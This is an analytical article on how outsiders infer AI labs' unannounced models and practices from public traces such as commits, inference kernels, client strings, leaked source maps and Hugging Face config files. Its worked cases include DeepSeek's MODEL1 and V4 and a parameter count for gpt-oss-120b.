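# Inferring AI Labs' Internal Practices from Public Repositories, Model Hubs and Other Open Traces

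## What outsiders want to know about AI labs and why they must infer it

*GPT-5.6 Canary Signals and Codex CLI Readiness* (2026), a guide for developers, reported that by early June 2026 the name GPT-5.6 had appeared briefly in the backend logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The log entry was slim evidence, but it was an accurate sign of a model that OpenAI did not announce until 26 June, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

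AI labs, the companies and research groups that build large AI models, publish some of their work but keep most of their training methods, schedules and safety procedures secret. They still leave code, model files, price lists, job advertisements, research papers and policy pages in public view. A trace is any public by-product of a lab's work from which a reader can infer something the lab has not disclosed. Journalists, forecasters, rival engineers and government analysts read traces. The practice resembles open-source intelligence, the older practice of drawing conclusions about states and armies from published material.

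Many of these readers' questions are about timing. A company that builds its product on someone else's model has to decide whether to wait for the next one, and some people bet on the date. *GPT-5.6 Canary Signals and Codex CLI Readiness* reports that in early June, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of a public release of GPT-5.6 by the end of the month at 80–89%. On 26 June OpenAI opened the model only to a small group of partners. General release followed on 9 July, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost in *GPT-5.6全量放送，Codex正式并入ChatGPT*. OpenAI explained that it had begun with a limited preview at the US government's request, which nobody could have worked out from a log entry.

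Outsiders also want to know how large a model is, what data and methods the lab used to train it, and how much compute the training took, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). The answers matter because a high test score means less if the training data included the test questions, copyright holders want to know whose texts a lab copied, and some laws impose duties when a model's training compute exceeds a set amount.

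Outsiders also want to know about a lab's safety practices, including which tests it runs before a release, who can stop a release, and how it monitors the models its own staff use. These questions are the hardest for outsiders to settle. They can check a guess about a release date within weeks or months, and a guess about a model's size if the lab publishes the model. But safety practice is largely what people do inside the company, and the lab may never publish anything that outsiders could use to check a claim about it.

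### Repositories, models and the files that go with them

A repository is a folder of code or model files together with the recorded history of its changes, usually hosted on GitHub or Hugging Face. Each recorded change is called a commit and includes an author, a date and the exact lines added or removed. Outsiders care about the history as much as the current state because a deleted line usually remains readable in an earlier commit. A pull request is a proposed change that others discuss before it is accepted, and in a public repository outsiders can read the proposal too.

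OpenAI keeps the code of Codex in a public repository. One fairly typical pull request there is *Backport refreshed bundled model metadata to 0.144*, in which the user sayan-oai proposed in July 2026 to copy newer information about GPT-5.6 into a stable version of the program that still shipped with older settings. According to its list of checks, forty automated tests had passed and sayan-oai had verified that GPT-5.6 Sol did not include the "ultrafast" service tier. The remark about the tier was meant for colleagues reviewing the change, but an outsider can infer from it that OpenAI's software has a category called ultrafast and that the company's flagship model was not in it at the time. The outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI was selling such a tier, testing it or only planning it.

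The models themselves are, physically, very large collections of numbers. These numbers are the weights, or parameters, which a model learns in training, and their count is the model's size. If the maker lets anyone download them, the model is open-weight, even when the training data and code stay secret. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through the maker's product or interface. (A smaller group of developers publish data and training code as well, and "open source" in the strict sense belongs to them.)

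Open-weight models reach the public through model hubs, sites that host model files and their descriptions. Hugging Face is the largest. The weights come with a config file, a short text file that lists the number of layers, their widths and other settings. Software needs these settings to arrange the weights correctly.

Many recent models have two sizes because they use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token (roughly a word or part of a word) passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. V3, released by the Chinese lab DeepSeek in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters in total, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token. The total determines how much memory the model occupies, while the number of active parameters largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires. A rumoured parameter count for a closed model is therefore of little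 use unless it is clear whether it refers to total or active parameters.

Labs also describe their models in prose documents called model cards. A system card is a model card that reports more on safety tests.

### Publication, by-product and accident

How far to trust a trace depends a good deal on how it became public. A lab may have published it deliberately, it may be a by-product of ordinary work, or someone may have revealed it by accident.

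OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6 is a deliberate disclosure. In it, the company listed prices for three models, judged that the strongest, Sol, stayed below the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability in its own safety policy, and reported using more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for ways around its safeguards. Customers, courts and regulators can hold a company to such statements, so they are usually accurate. But they are incomplete because the company chooses what to disclose. OpenAI selected which test results to show and did not give a parameter count or a figure for training compute.

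Even so, an outsider can sometimes infer more from a deliberate disclosure than it states. Sol costs $5 per million input tokens and the smallest model, Luna, costs $1, with the same five-to-one ratio for output. The difference may mean that Sol takes several times as much computation to run. But companies also consider margins and competitors when they set prices, so the inference is weak without other evidence.

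Labs create by-products, such as config files and model names in menus, to make software work rather than to impress the public. This is the main reason to believe a by-product where one might doubt a press release. If a lab ships a false config file with its weights, the model will usually fail to load or produce nonsense. But this narrow purpose also limits what one can conclude from by-products. Code contains placeholders, experiments and plans that a lab later drops, and a model's name in a menu doesn't show how the lab trained the model or whether it will release it this month.

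Accidental exposures are the least edited traces, but they are often the hardest to verify. The log entry that named GPT-5.6 had already disappeared when *GPT-5.6 Canary Signals and Codex CLI Readiness* described it, so later readers had to rely on the people who had seen it. Readers can normally check a commit or a config file by opening the original.

In practice, by-products and accidents can be hard to tell apart. On 28 February 2026 the news site PiunikaWeb (2026) reported, as an accidental leak, that an OpenAI engineer had opened a pull request in the public Codex repository with the name GPT-5.4 in it. By 2 March there was a second pull request, which passed gpt-5.4 to a function as the model to use and added a command to switch on a "Fast mode" for it. Contributors normally propose changes to that repository in public, so only including the name could have been an accident. In the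 same article, PiunikaWeb relayed a user's claim that alpha-gpt-5.4 had appeared in a public list of available models, but it found no independent source for the claim. The two pull requests deserve more weight than the list because other people could inspect them, and whether OpenAI meant to show the name hardly affects that.

### The decline in what labs disclose

Outsiders would need to infer less if labs published the facts, and leading labs once published many of them. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's parameter count (175 billion), training data mixture and compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Copyright suits have since given labs another reason not to disclose their training data, because a list of sources may help a plaintiff.

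In October of that year, researchers led from Stanford University published *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which tried to measure how much developers of large general-purpose models disclose. The researchers defined 100 specific pieces of information, called indicators, and gave a company one point for each that it had adequately made public. They intended to repeat the index so that readers could see which developers became more or less open. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report the third edition and summarise the earlier two in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

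| Edition | Companies scored | Average (of 100) | Highest | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public material |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled six |

The drop from 58 to 40.69 may overstate the change in company behaviour, and the averages alone don't show how much of it is due to behaviour. For the 2025 edition, the researchers wrote 55 new indicators, kept nine unchanged, and made the other 36 by altering, splitting or merging older ones. They also made some criteria stricter. A company used to earn a point for clearly describing several of its model's capabilities, but now it must list the capabilities that it specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. The set of companies also changed, with Alibaba,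 DeepSeek and xAI scored for the first time.

Some of the evidence for a decline does not depend on which indicators the index uses. In 2024, 14 companies prepared reports for the index; in 2025 the researchers approached 23 and seven agreed. AI21 Labs, one of the more open firms, disclosed its training compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP), energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but none of the three in 2025. Rankings are also somewhat more reliable than averages, since every company in an edition is scored on the same indicators. Among the six companies that the researchers scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI came first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025.

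Companies disclose least about training. Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern the data, labour, compute, energy, methods and cost that go into a model. The median company satisfied six of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI satisfied at most three each, and Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none. Companies did better on safety, where most publish some evaluation of risks, but Wan and colleagues found that they often said little about their methods and seldom gave enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

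Published facts can be hard to find as well. For the six companies that sent no report, the researchers searched websites, GitHub repositories, model cards, papers and regulatory filings by hand, and used an AI agent to search the same kinds of source. On average, the agent found information that the human team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that the team had found on eight. But on training inputs, it added at most one indicator for any company. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the need to read a few documents closely. It also suggests, but does not prove, that little more information about training was public.

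Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, tested whether open-weight developers, who give away the model itself, keep up their documentation from one release to the next. They took 41 model entries (a release, or a group of variants documented together) from 17 families, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and scored each on 24 of the 2025 index's indicators. These indicators concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. An AI model drafted the scores, and both researchers then checked every one against the documents. They applied the same criteria to every entry, so a change in criteria cannot explain their results.

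The 27 open-weight entries averaged 5.19 out of 24, with a high of 10. The 14 entries whose makers also publish data and code averaged 16.07, though part of that gap follows from the definition because several indicators cover the publication of data and code. Ten families had successive releases, which allowed 24 comparisons. The score fell in 11 of them, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. On individual indicators, later releases lost 38 disclosures and gained 28. DeepSeek's six entries scored, in order, 6, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3.

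The tilt of 38 to 28 is modest, and the sample is not representative. It consists almost entirely of models with a technical report, which probably favours better-documented ones, and it contains no closed models. Scores also moved in both directions. Meta's fell from 10 for Llama 1 to 6 for Llama 2, then rose to 8 for Llama 3.1. Meta's Llama 1 report named its data sources and the share of training text drawn from each. By Llama 3.1 Meta was again describing how it processed its data, but it never restored the breakdown by named source. An unchanged score can also hide changes in what a lab discloses. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI scored 17 for both OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, but it dropped three disclosures and added three new ones between them.

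A zero on one of these indicators means only that the documents did not meet the requirement, and Islam and Zaman are careful not to infer that the lab skipped the practice. A lab that cleaned its data exactly as before but did not say so in the new report scores zero, as does a lab that publishes useful but incomplete information. Only two of the 41 entries satisfied the indicator for compute in the final training run. The makers of several others had stated a compute budget or the number of GPU-hours, but without enough detail on the method or on which stage of training the figure covered. Someone who knows the type of chip can convert GPU-hours into a rough figure for compute, so outsiders may still be able to estimate a model's compute fairly well even if it scored zero on this indicator.

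## Code repositories and shipped software as evidence of unreleased models

Facts about an unannounced model end up in public code, sometimes months before the announcement, because customers, cloud companies and the lab's own apps need software that can run or call the model from the day it comes out. The lab has less choice about what to leave out of this code than out of the model's documentation, which it writes at the end of the work.

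### Why public code mentions a model before its launch

Most companies that run open-weight models use an inference library, a shared program that loads a model's weights and does the arithmetic to generate text. Two widely used ones, vLLM and SGLang, are open source. These libraries rely on kernels, small programs written for a particular family of graphics chips (GPUs), each of which does one heavy step of the arithmetic as fast as the chip allows. A kernel is fast because its author fixes in advance how many numbers it reads, in which format and in which order. A model with a new internal design therefore usually needs new kernels, which someone has to write and test before the launch.

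Adding support for a new model can take a lot of work. DeepSeek's V4, released on 24 April 2026, has layers that store earlier text in three ways. To support it, vLLM's developers had to fit five kinds of stored data into three sizes of memory block and combine many small steps into larger kernels. LMSYS (2026), the group behind SGLang, described its own support for V4 the next day. All this would be hard to do in a day, so the partners had probably received details of the model before its release. There is direct evidence of such early access for an earlier DeepSeek model, V3.2-Exp. In its launch post, vLLM (2025) mentioned that its software had reached the expected scores on two tests with "a previous version of the model weights".

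Outsiders need a client to use a closed model, but they don't need kernels, because the model runs on the maker's own machines. The client is the program on the user's computer that sends requests to the maker's servers. Each request names the model that should answer it, and the server rejects a name it doesn't recognise. The client may also need information about how much text the model accepts or which speeds it offers. Companies often distribute an updated client before a launch so that users already have a version that works with the new model. Developers commonly compress or compile a program before shipping it, which removes most of the names programmers gave its parts. But a model's identifier has to remain as readable text, known as a string, because the server compares it letter by letter. Anyone who downloads the update can search it for such strings.

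### How to read a commit

A commit's page on GitHub shows the author, date, changed lines, a short message and an identifier computed from the commit's contents. Two people who cite the same identifier are therefore looking at the same change. The date is weaker evidence because an author can set it to any value.

How strongly a code change suggests an unreleased model usually depends on which file it affects and what would go wrong if the new line were false. A model's name in a comment is weak evidence, because it may be a leftover or a joke and the program runs the same without it. A name in the code that chooses between kernels is better evidence, because someone must have had two designs to choose between. A number that tells a kernel how many bytes to read is better still, because a wrong number, like a false config file, makes the model produce nonsense.

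FlashMLA, DeepSeek's public library of attention kernels, contains many such numbers. Attention is the step in which a model uses earlier tokens to produce the next one. For each earlier token, the model stores a key, which determines how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds the information it contributes. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and takes up a lot of expensive memory, so labs work hard to shrink it.

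A copy of FlashMLA's interface file on Hugging Face includes the cache layout for DeepSeek's V3.2, which uses 656 bytes per token. The first 512 bytes hold 512 numbers in FP8, a format that uses one byte per number. The next 16 bytes hold four scale factors, which restore those numbers to their proper size. The last 128 bytes hold 64 numbers that also encode the token's position, stored at two bytes each for accuracy. The model therefore stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token, besides the scale factors.

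The same file also reveals a mechanism, through an optional argument called attn_sink. Attention normally gives each earlier token *j* a weight of exp(*z*ⱼ)/*S*, where *z*ⱼ is its relevance score and *S* is the sum of exp(*z*) over all those tokens, so the weights add up to one. According to the file, if the caller supplies a sink value *s*, the kernel multiplies its output by *S*/(*S* + exp(*s*)). The *S* cancels, and each token's weight becomes exp(*z*ⱼ)/(*S* + exp(*s*)). The weights now add up to less than one, so the model can give every token little weight. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on the model, gives the same formula. Someone who had only the interface file could have worked out the mechanism from this argument, but not whether a coming model would use it. The copy also lacks the original file's history, so it doesn't show when DeepSeek added the line.

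Removed lines can also be evidence. In *Inside DeepSeek's FlashMLA Update*, PaperAgent found that a January 2026 commit to this file removed a label marking some arguments as specific to an unknown "MODEL1", but kept the arguments. The copy on Hugging Face fits that account, since it contains the arguments but names only V3, V3.1 and V3.2. Someone who read only that copy would see an unexplained second cache, with no sign that DeepSeek had built it for another model.

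### MODEL1 and DeepSeek-V4

Developers noticed the name MODEL1 in DeepSeek's GitHub code on 20 and 21 January 2026. TechNode reported that it appeared next to V32, the code's identifier for V3.2, which suggested a separate model rather than a new setting for V3.2. *DeepSeek reveals MODEL1 architecture in GitHub update ahead of V4* (Gülen, 2026) reported 28 mentions across 114 files. Since 28 mentions can appear in at most 28 files, 114 is presumably the number of files searched. The number of mentions is weak evidence about the model, because a programmer can change it just by reorganising the code.

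The differences between the two models' code were much more informative. Gülen and TechNode both listed changes to the cache layout, how the kernel reads FP8 numbers, and sparsity, where the model reads only some earlier tokens. DeepSeek did not comment. Three months later it published V4's weights and a long technical report, so we can check each of the January guesses.

The cache layout held up almost to the byte. PaperAgent had read MODEL1's layout as 576 bytes per token, against 656 for V3.2. In vLLM's code for the released V4, the figure is 584. This consists of 448 bytes of one-byte numbers, 128 bytes for the part that encodes position, and 8 bytes of scale factors. The first two add up to 576, so PaperAgent had the size of the data right and left out the scale factors. (It also made a mistake about the older model, giving V3's data as 128 bytes instead of 512. The three parts it listed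 add up to 272, which should have been a warning.)

The guess about the head dimension (the length of the vectors that attention compares) was also right. Gülen reported that MODEL1 returned to a single standard of 512. In V3.2, a key has 576 numbers and a value has 512. In V4, both have 512 because DeepSeek uses one stored entry as both key and value.

This sharing also explains a stranger item on Gülen's list, a feature called "Value Vector Position Awareness". Models like these mark a token's position by rotating part of its key, and they normally leave the value unrotated. If one entry serves as both key and value, the value gets rotated too. The January readers had noticed something real, but the label makes a side effect sound like a new ability. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the rotated values would put absolute positions into the output, so the model applies a reverse rotation afterwards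 to leave only the relative distance between tokens.

Developers also interpreted the second cache correctly, as far as the code allowed. FlashMLA's interface lets a query read entries beyond those in the main cache. V4 does need two sets of entries, because each query reads the most recent 128 tokens in full, along with entries that summarise older text. But the January accounts left out the summarising, which is V4's main innovation. Some layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry and select the most relevant entries, while others merge every 128 and read them all. A kernel needs only the location of each entry, so its interface can look much the same whether an entry represents one token or 128.

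The omission was large, because nearly all of the memory saving comes from the merging. The new layout makes each entry only 11% smaller (584 bytes instead of 656), but with a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs only 10% of the cache memory that V3.2 does. People who read the commit were right about the details they could see and right to expect that DeepSeek would save memory, but they would have badly underestimated how much.

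Gülen reported that the code supported both Nvidia's Hopper chips and the newer Blackwell generation, and vLLM's V4 software targets both. This is evidence about which chips people would run the model on, not necessarily which chips DeepSeek trained it on. *DeepSeek-V4* also describes tests of one of the company's techniques on Huawei chips, and a library of kernels for Nvidia chips was very unlikely to reveal those tests.

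Other guesses in the January coverage came from DeepSeek's recent papers, though readers could easily think they came from the code. The papers described Engram, a memory module that looks up stored facts, and mHC, a new way of connecting a model's layers. TechNode relayed speculation that V4 would use both. V4 uses mHC, but DeepSeek does not list Engram among its upgrades. Gülen had expected Engram to help the model handle more than a million tokens. V4 accepts a million, but *DeepSeek-V4* attributes this to the compressed attention.

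Guesses about size were less accurate. On 11 April, Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 Expected to Launch in Late April with Massive Parameter Scale* (2026) relayed reports of about 1 trillion total parameters and 32–37 billion active. Those figures match neither the larger version of V4, which has 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active, nor the smaller one, which has 284 billion and 13 billion. Attention kernels could not have revealed the model's size because they don't record how many layers it has or how many sub-networks it chooses from. They also contained nothing about V4's training, such as the more than 32 trillion tokens of data or the switch to the Muon training algorithm.

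Gülen's article also linked MODEL1 to earlier reports that V4 would appear in mid-February, around the Lunar New Year, and its subheading presented the GitHub discovery itself as a hint of that date. But the prediction came from press sources, and nothing Gülen described in the code pointed to February. Newsquawk, a financial news service, later relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that DeepSeek needed more time to train its flagship and would release only a minor upgrade before the holiday. In April, The Standard's *Waiting for DeepSeek new model to test Chinas AI ambitions* still described V4 as "nowhere in sight". Gizchina reported that V4 had missed two target windows and correctly forecast a release in late April. Muller (2026), in *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*, reported that the release came on 24 April, about 93 days after MODEL1 became publicly visible,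 and the model card from DeepSeek (2026) gives the same release date.

There is strong evidence that MODEL1 was V4. V4 has the dimension, the cache layout and the two sets of entries that developers had found in the MODEL1 code, and vLLM uses FlashMLA to run V4. In January, though, the name could equally have belonged to an experiment that DeepSeek never meant to release. *Source code for mate.flashmla* shows that Moore Threads, a Chinese chip maker, also uses "model1" in the file names of its own FlashMLA-compatible library. Finding the name there would not have added much evidence, because a company that copies an interface will often copy its names too.

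### Model names in Codex and Antigravity

OpenAI's models are closed, so traces in its Codex program consist mainly of names and settings. The name GPT-5.6 was circulating before the sighting in early June 2026. Codersera's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a guide that warned readers against invented specifications, already mentioned traces in Codex logs on 19 May. At that point there was no announcement, no test result and no way for customers to call the model. The name turned out to be right, but it did not reveal that OpenAI would release three models under it. Vaughan's *GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* (2026) called this the first release that OpenAI had presented as an explicit family of three tiers.

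In June, pull request 29644 in the public Codex repository kept GPT-5.6 from becoming the program's default model. Such a change makes sense if a client might otherwise select a new model for everyone as soon as it appears in the list. An outsider could infer that OpenAI was preparing Codex for GPT-5.6 but did not want to switch every user to it automatically. This fits what happened on 26 June, when about twenty partner organisations got access and everyone else had to wait. But OpenAI might have made the same change for a model that was expensive, slow or unfinished.

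The GPT-5.6 that customers received on 9 July may also have differed from whatever the name referred to in the May logs. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration.

Reports of identifiers in Codex that linked the name Astra to GPT-6 appeared on 3 September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison quoted OpenAI's plan to release the model first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers over the following days. Someone who saw the identifiers that morning learned which name went with which generation of model, but had little time to use the information.

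| Trace | Date of trace | Days to first release | Days to general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODEL1 in FlashMLA | 20–21 January 2026 | 93–94 | 93–94 |
| GPT-5.6 in Codex logs | by 19 May 2026 | at least 38 | at least 51 |
| GPT-5.6 in pull request 29644 | June 2026 | at most 25 | at most 38 |
| Astra and GPT-6 in Codex | 3 September 2026 | 0 | a few |

The appearance of a name in code is a poor guide to a launch date, because the interval between the two ranged from zero to more than ninety days. The kind of code may explain some of this variation. Kernels take longer to write than a line in a list of models, and other companies have to build on them, so they should appear earlier. But four traces of three models are too few to confirm this. The sample is also biased, since journalists write about strings that seem to refer to an upcoming flagship model and seldom return to the ones that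 came to nothing.

The reliability of a trace seems to depend on what the software needs to work. A kernel must match the model's architecture or the arithmetic fails, which is why the January readers could get V4's cache layout nearly right to the byte. A client and a server must use the same spelling of a model's name, but the lab can attach that name to a different version or abandon it without breaking anything. The planned launch date usually doesn't affect how a program runs, so programmers have no reason to put it in the code. Forecasters who want a date have to look elsewhere, and in DeepSeek's case the best late forecast came from reporters with sources.

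Codenames are weaker evidence than official names. In October 2026, codenames for unannounced models turned up in Antigravity, Google's program for writing software with AI. A codename's presence there makes it likely that someone at Google had tested the model, or at least prepared the software to support it. It does not establish how large the model is, how well it performs or whether Google will release it. Several codenames may refer to successive versions of one model, or to one model with different settings. Some may refer to other companies' models, which Antigravity has offered since its launch. Counting codenames is therefore a bad way to estimate how many products are coming. One of Anthropic's models had two internal names, Mythos and Capybara, according to a draft announcement that Fortune (2026) obtained in March after Anthropic mistakenly left close to 3,000 files publicly accessible.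 By July, Anthropic was publishing research done with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Someone who had found the two names separately in software, without seeing the draft, would probably have predicted two models.

### The Claude Code source exposure

A few days after Fortune's report about the draft, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Claude Code is a client in the sense used above, and users install it from npm, a public registry of software packages. Anthropic publishes the program there in a scrambled form that computers can run but people find hard to read. Its engineers trace errors back to the original code with a source map, a file that links each piece of the scrambled program to the line it came from. Companies normally keep that file private.

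Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, which Anthropic published on 30 March 2026 according to *Inside Claude Code*, included a source map. Axios reported in *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) that the file pointed to an archive of the complete source on Anthropic's own cloud storage. Chaofan Shou quickly found it and drew attention to it on X. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the leak exposed nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines. Anthropic withdrew the version, but GitHub users had already made more than 40,000 copies.

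Anthropic confirmed that the code was genuine, which companies seldom do after a leak. In a statement to several news organisations, it called the event "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said the release had exposed no customer data or credentials. Outsiders no longer had to question whether the code was authentic, but they still had to work out which parts described the product people were using and which described plans.

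Much of the interest was in feature flags, which let a company include a feature in a program and turn it on later, or only for some users. Axios counted dozens for abilities that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, appeared to be fully built but had not shipped. It described three. In the first, Claude would review its latest session for possible improvements and carry what it learned into later conversations. The second was a persistent assistant that would keep working in the background while the user was idle. The third let users control Claude from a phone or another browser. *Inside Claude Code* gives two internal names, autoDream and Kairos, which seem to belong to the first and second. The Decoder's *Anthropic accidentally publishes Claude Code source code for anyone to find* also mentions references to unreleased models.

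Of the three features, only remote control had demonstrably reached users. Axios noted in the same list that Anthropic had already rolled it out for Claude Code, so it can't count as a successful prediction. Its place in a list of unshipped features shows how easily one can misread a flag. The code contains the switch, but a company can set it from its servers, separately for each group of users, and one can't tell from the source alone how it is set. The code is good evidence that Anthropic had built the session review and the background assistant by March 2026, but much weaker evidence that customers would get them in that form, and no evidence of when. The coverage that spring did not establish that either had shipped.

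The half a million lines of source also contained less about Anthropic's models than one might expect. Claude Code sends text to a model on Anthropic's servers and acts on the reply, so its code doesn't need to include the model's weights, number of layers or cache size. Axios reported that the exposed files included some internal data on model performance, which competitors may well have found useful. But the few lines in which FlashMLA fixed a dimension at 512 were better evidence of an unreleased model's architecture than all of Claude Code's source.

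## Config files and weights on model hubs: architecture, size and ancestry

Once a lab publishes a model's weights, outsiders no longer have to guess the architecture from kernels. They can read the number of layers in the config file, work out the model's size from a few other settings, and compare the weights with those of other open models. The comparison lets them check whether the lab trained the model from scratch, which labs often claim but seldom document.

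### What each file reveals

A short config file can reveal much of a model's architecture. For example, the file on Hugging Face for a third-party model with the same design as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b lists 36 layers, 128 experts (the sub-networks in a mixture of experts), 4 experts per token, 64 attention heads and a maximum text length of 131,072 tokens. It also shows that layers that attend to the whole text alternate with layers that attend only to the most recent part.

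Some values in a config file are less reliable than others. A config on Hugging Face for a model shaped like gpt-oss-20b, the smaller gpt-oss model, lists a coefficient of 0.9 for the training penalty that pushes a model to use its experts evenly. This number is poor evidence of how OpenAI trained anything, because software libraries fill in such values by default and the finished model runs equally well if the number is wrong. The config also records that it was saved with version 4.57.3 of the library, so the file can't be older than that release, though the model could be.

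The tokenizer files list the model's vocabulary, including reserved tokens that mark, for example, where a message begins. The chat template is a short program that turns a conversation into the single stream of text the model reads. Labs train a chat model on one layout, so the template is one of the few files that reflect how they trained it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the gpt-oss layout, which has separate channels for the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer. Someone with only the template could have inferred that OpenAI trained the model to reason before answering and to use tools, but not how well it did either.

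A large model's weights fill several files, and the weight index records which file holds each tensor, a named block of numbers such as one layer's attention matrix. In the common safetensors format, each file begins with a header that gives the name, shape and number format of every tensor inside. The header takes up only kilobytes, so one can read a model's structure without downloading the model. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) uses the headers to work out which samples of the weights to fetch. Its program can compare a 7-billion-parameter model with others after reading 100–300 MB instead of about 15 GB.

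The upload history is less useful than a commit history like FlashMLA's. About three months after release, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* repository had 18 commits by six contributors, with messages such as "Update LICENSE". An earlier listing of the repository shows that a whole folder of weights was uploaded in one commit. Such a history records how a lab packaged a model but contains almost nothing about how the lab trained it. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025), in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream*, studied 325 families of models that had repositories on both GitHub and Hugging Face. Contributors on Hugging Face mostly changed descriptions and set-up files, while work on training code stayed on GitHub. Changes appeared on Hugging Face an average of 15.82 days after similar ones on GitHub, so an upload date can be weeks later than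 the work behind it.

### Counting the parameters of gpt-oss-120b

A few days before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, repositories named gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b appeared on Hugging Face under unfamiliar accounts. TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI's open-source AI model release is imminent* reported that the accounts' members included OpenAI staff and that the repositories had since been deleted. Screenshots and a config file survived. The file described 128 experts with four in use at a time, a large vocabulary and sliding-window attention, in which some layers process only recent text.

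At that point readers could not verify that the file was OpenAI's. The company later more or less confirmed it with a joke in *Introducing gpt-oss*, which includes a sample conversation in which the model is told that "Some details about you have leaked onto the internet" and asked to work out how many experts it has per layer.

The config in the repository's folder of original weights is only 377 bytes long, but its settings are enough to calculate the model's size. Most of the parameters are in the experts. The model represents each token as 2,880 numbers (its width), and each expert's inner width is also 2,880. The config doesn't give the number of matrices in an expert, but a setting called swiglu_limit points to SwiGLU, a gated design known to use three. Two transform the input in parallel, and the third transforms the combined result. One expert therefore has 3 × 2,880 × 2,880 parameters,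 or about 24.9 million. Each of the 36 layers has 128 experts, so the experts have 114.66 billion parameters in total.

Attention adds much less. Each layer has 64 query heads that produce 64 numbers each, or 4,096 in total. The 8 key heads and 8 value heads produce 512 numbers per group, and an output matrix converts 4,096 numbers back to 2,880. That makes 2,880 × (4,096 + 512 + 512 + 4,096) parameters per layer. (Many models set the size of a head to the width divided by the number of heads, which would give 45 here instead of 64. Someone who assumed this would underestimate attention by about 30% but hardly change the total.)

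The last large part is the embeddings. An embedding table has one row of 2,880 numbers for each of the 201,088 tokens in the vocabulary. The config sets the word embeddings as "untied", so the model has two separate tables, one for input tokens and one for output tokens.

| Part | Calculation | Result (billions) | OpenAI's figure (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3 × 2,880 × 2,880 × 128 × 36 | 114.66 | 114.71 |
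| Attention | 2,880 × 9,216 × 36 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Embeddings | 2 × 201,088 × 2,880 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Total | | 116.78 | 116.83 |
| Active per token | see below | 5.12 | 5.13 |

The calculation misses OpenAI's total by about 50 million parameters. The difference comes from the routers, which choose the experts for each token, and the constants that each expert adds to its results. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120b*, a reference page on the released model, takes the same layer count and width from the published config.

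The active parameters comprise 4 of the 128 experts (3.58 billion), all of the attention (0.96 billion) and one embedding table (0.58 billion), for a total of about 5.1 billion. OpenAI counts the output table but not the input table, perhaps because the model looks up only one row of the input table. Counting both gives 5.7 billion, which is just as defensible, so two published figures for active parameters can differ by a tenth or more without either being wrong.

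File size provides an independent check. OpenAI stores the expert weights at 4.25 bits each. If the other weights take two bytes each, the files should total about 60.7 GiB, which is close to the 60.8 GiB OpenAI reports. The repository's page on Hugging Face shows 196 GB because the repository holds the same weights in three arrangements for different software, so an estimate of the model's size based on that figure would be too high by a factor of three.

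Researchers often have to estimate a model's size from the size of its files. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 851,000 models on Hugging Face, found size metadata for only 23.6% of them. Estimating sizes from the models' files raised coverage to 98%, although the estimates explained only 86% of the variation in a validation test.

### What the config could not show

The configs of the two gpt-oss models differ mainly in the number of layers (36 and 24) and experts (128 and 32). According to the model card, training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, almost ten times as many as the smaller one. The larger model uses only 1.4 times as many active parameters, so it would have needed about 1.4 times as much computing if OpenAI had trained both on the same amount of text. To estimate training compute from a parameter count, outsiders therefore also need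 the number of training tokens, which is not in the config.

The config also contains nothing about the training data. OpenAI describes the data as trillions of tokens of text with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge, and says it filtered out hazardous biological material. Outsiders could estimate the model's knowledge cutoff, June 2024, by questioning the model, but they couldn't detect the filtering from the config. For most models, they can't count on the developer to disclose such details. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models with disclosed, available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025.

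Size is not a reliable guide to quality either. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the larger gpt-oss model scored 80.1% without tools and the smaller one 71.5%. But on the 2025 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, the smaller model scored slightly higher when both could use tools (98.7% against 97.9%).

### Declared parents and matching shapes

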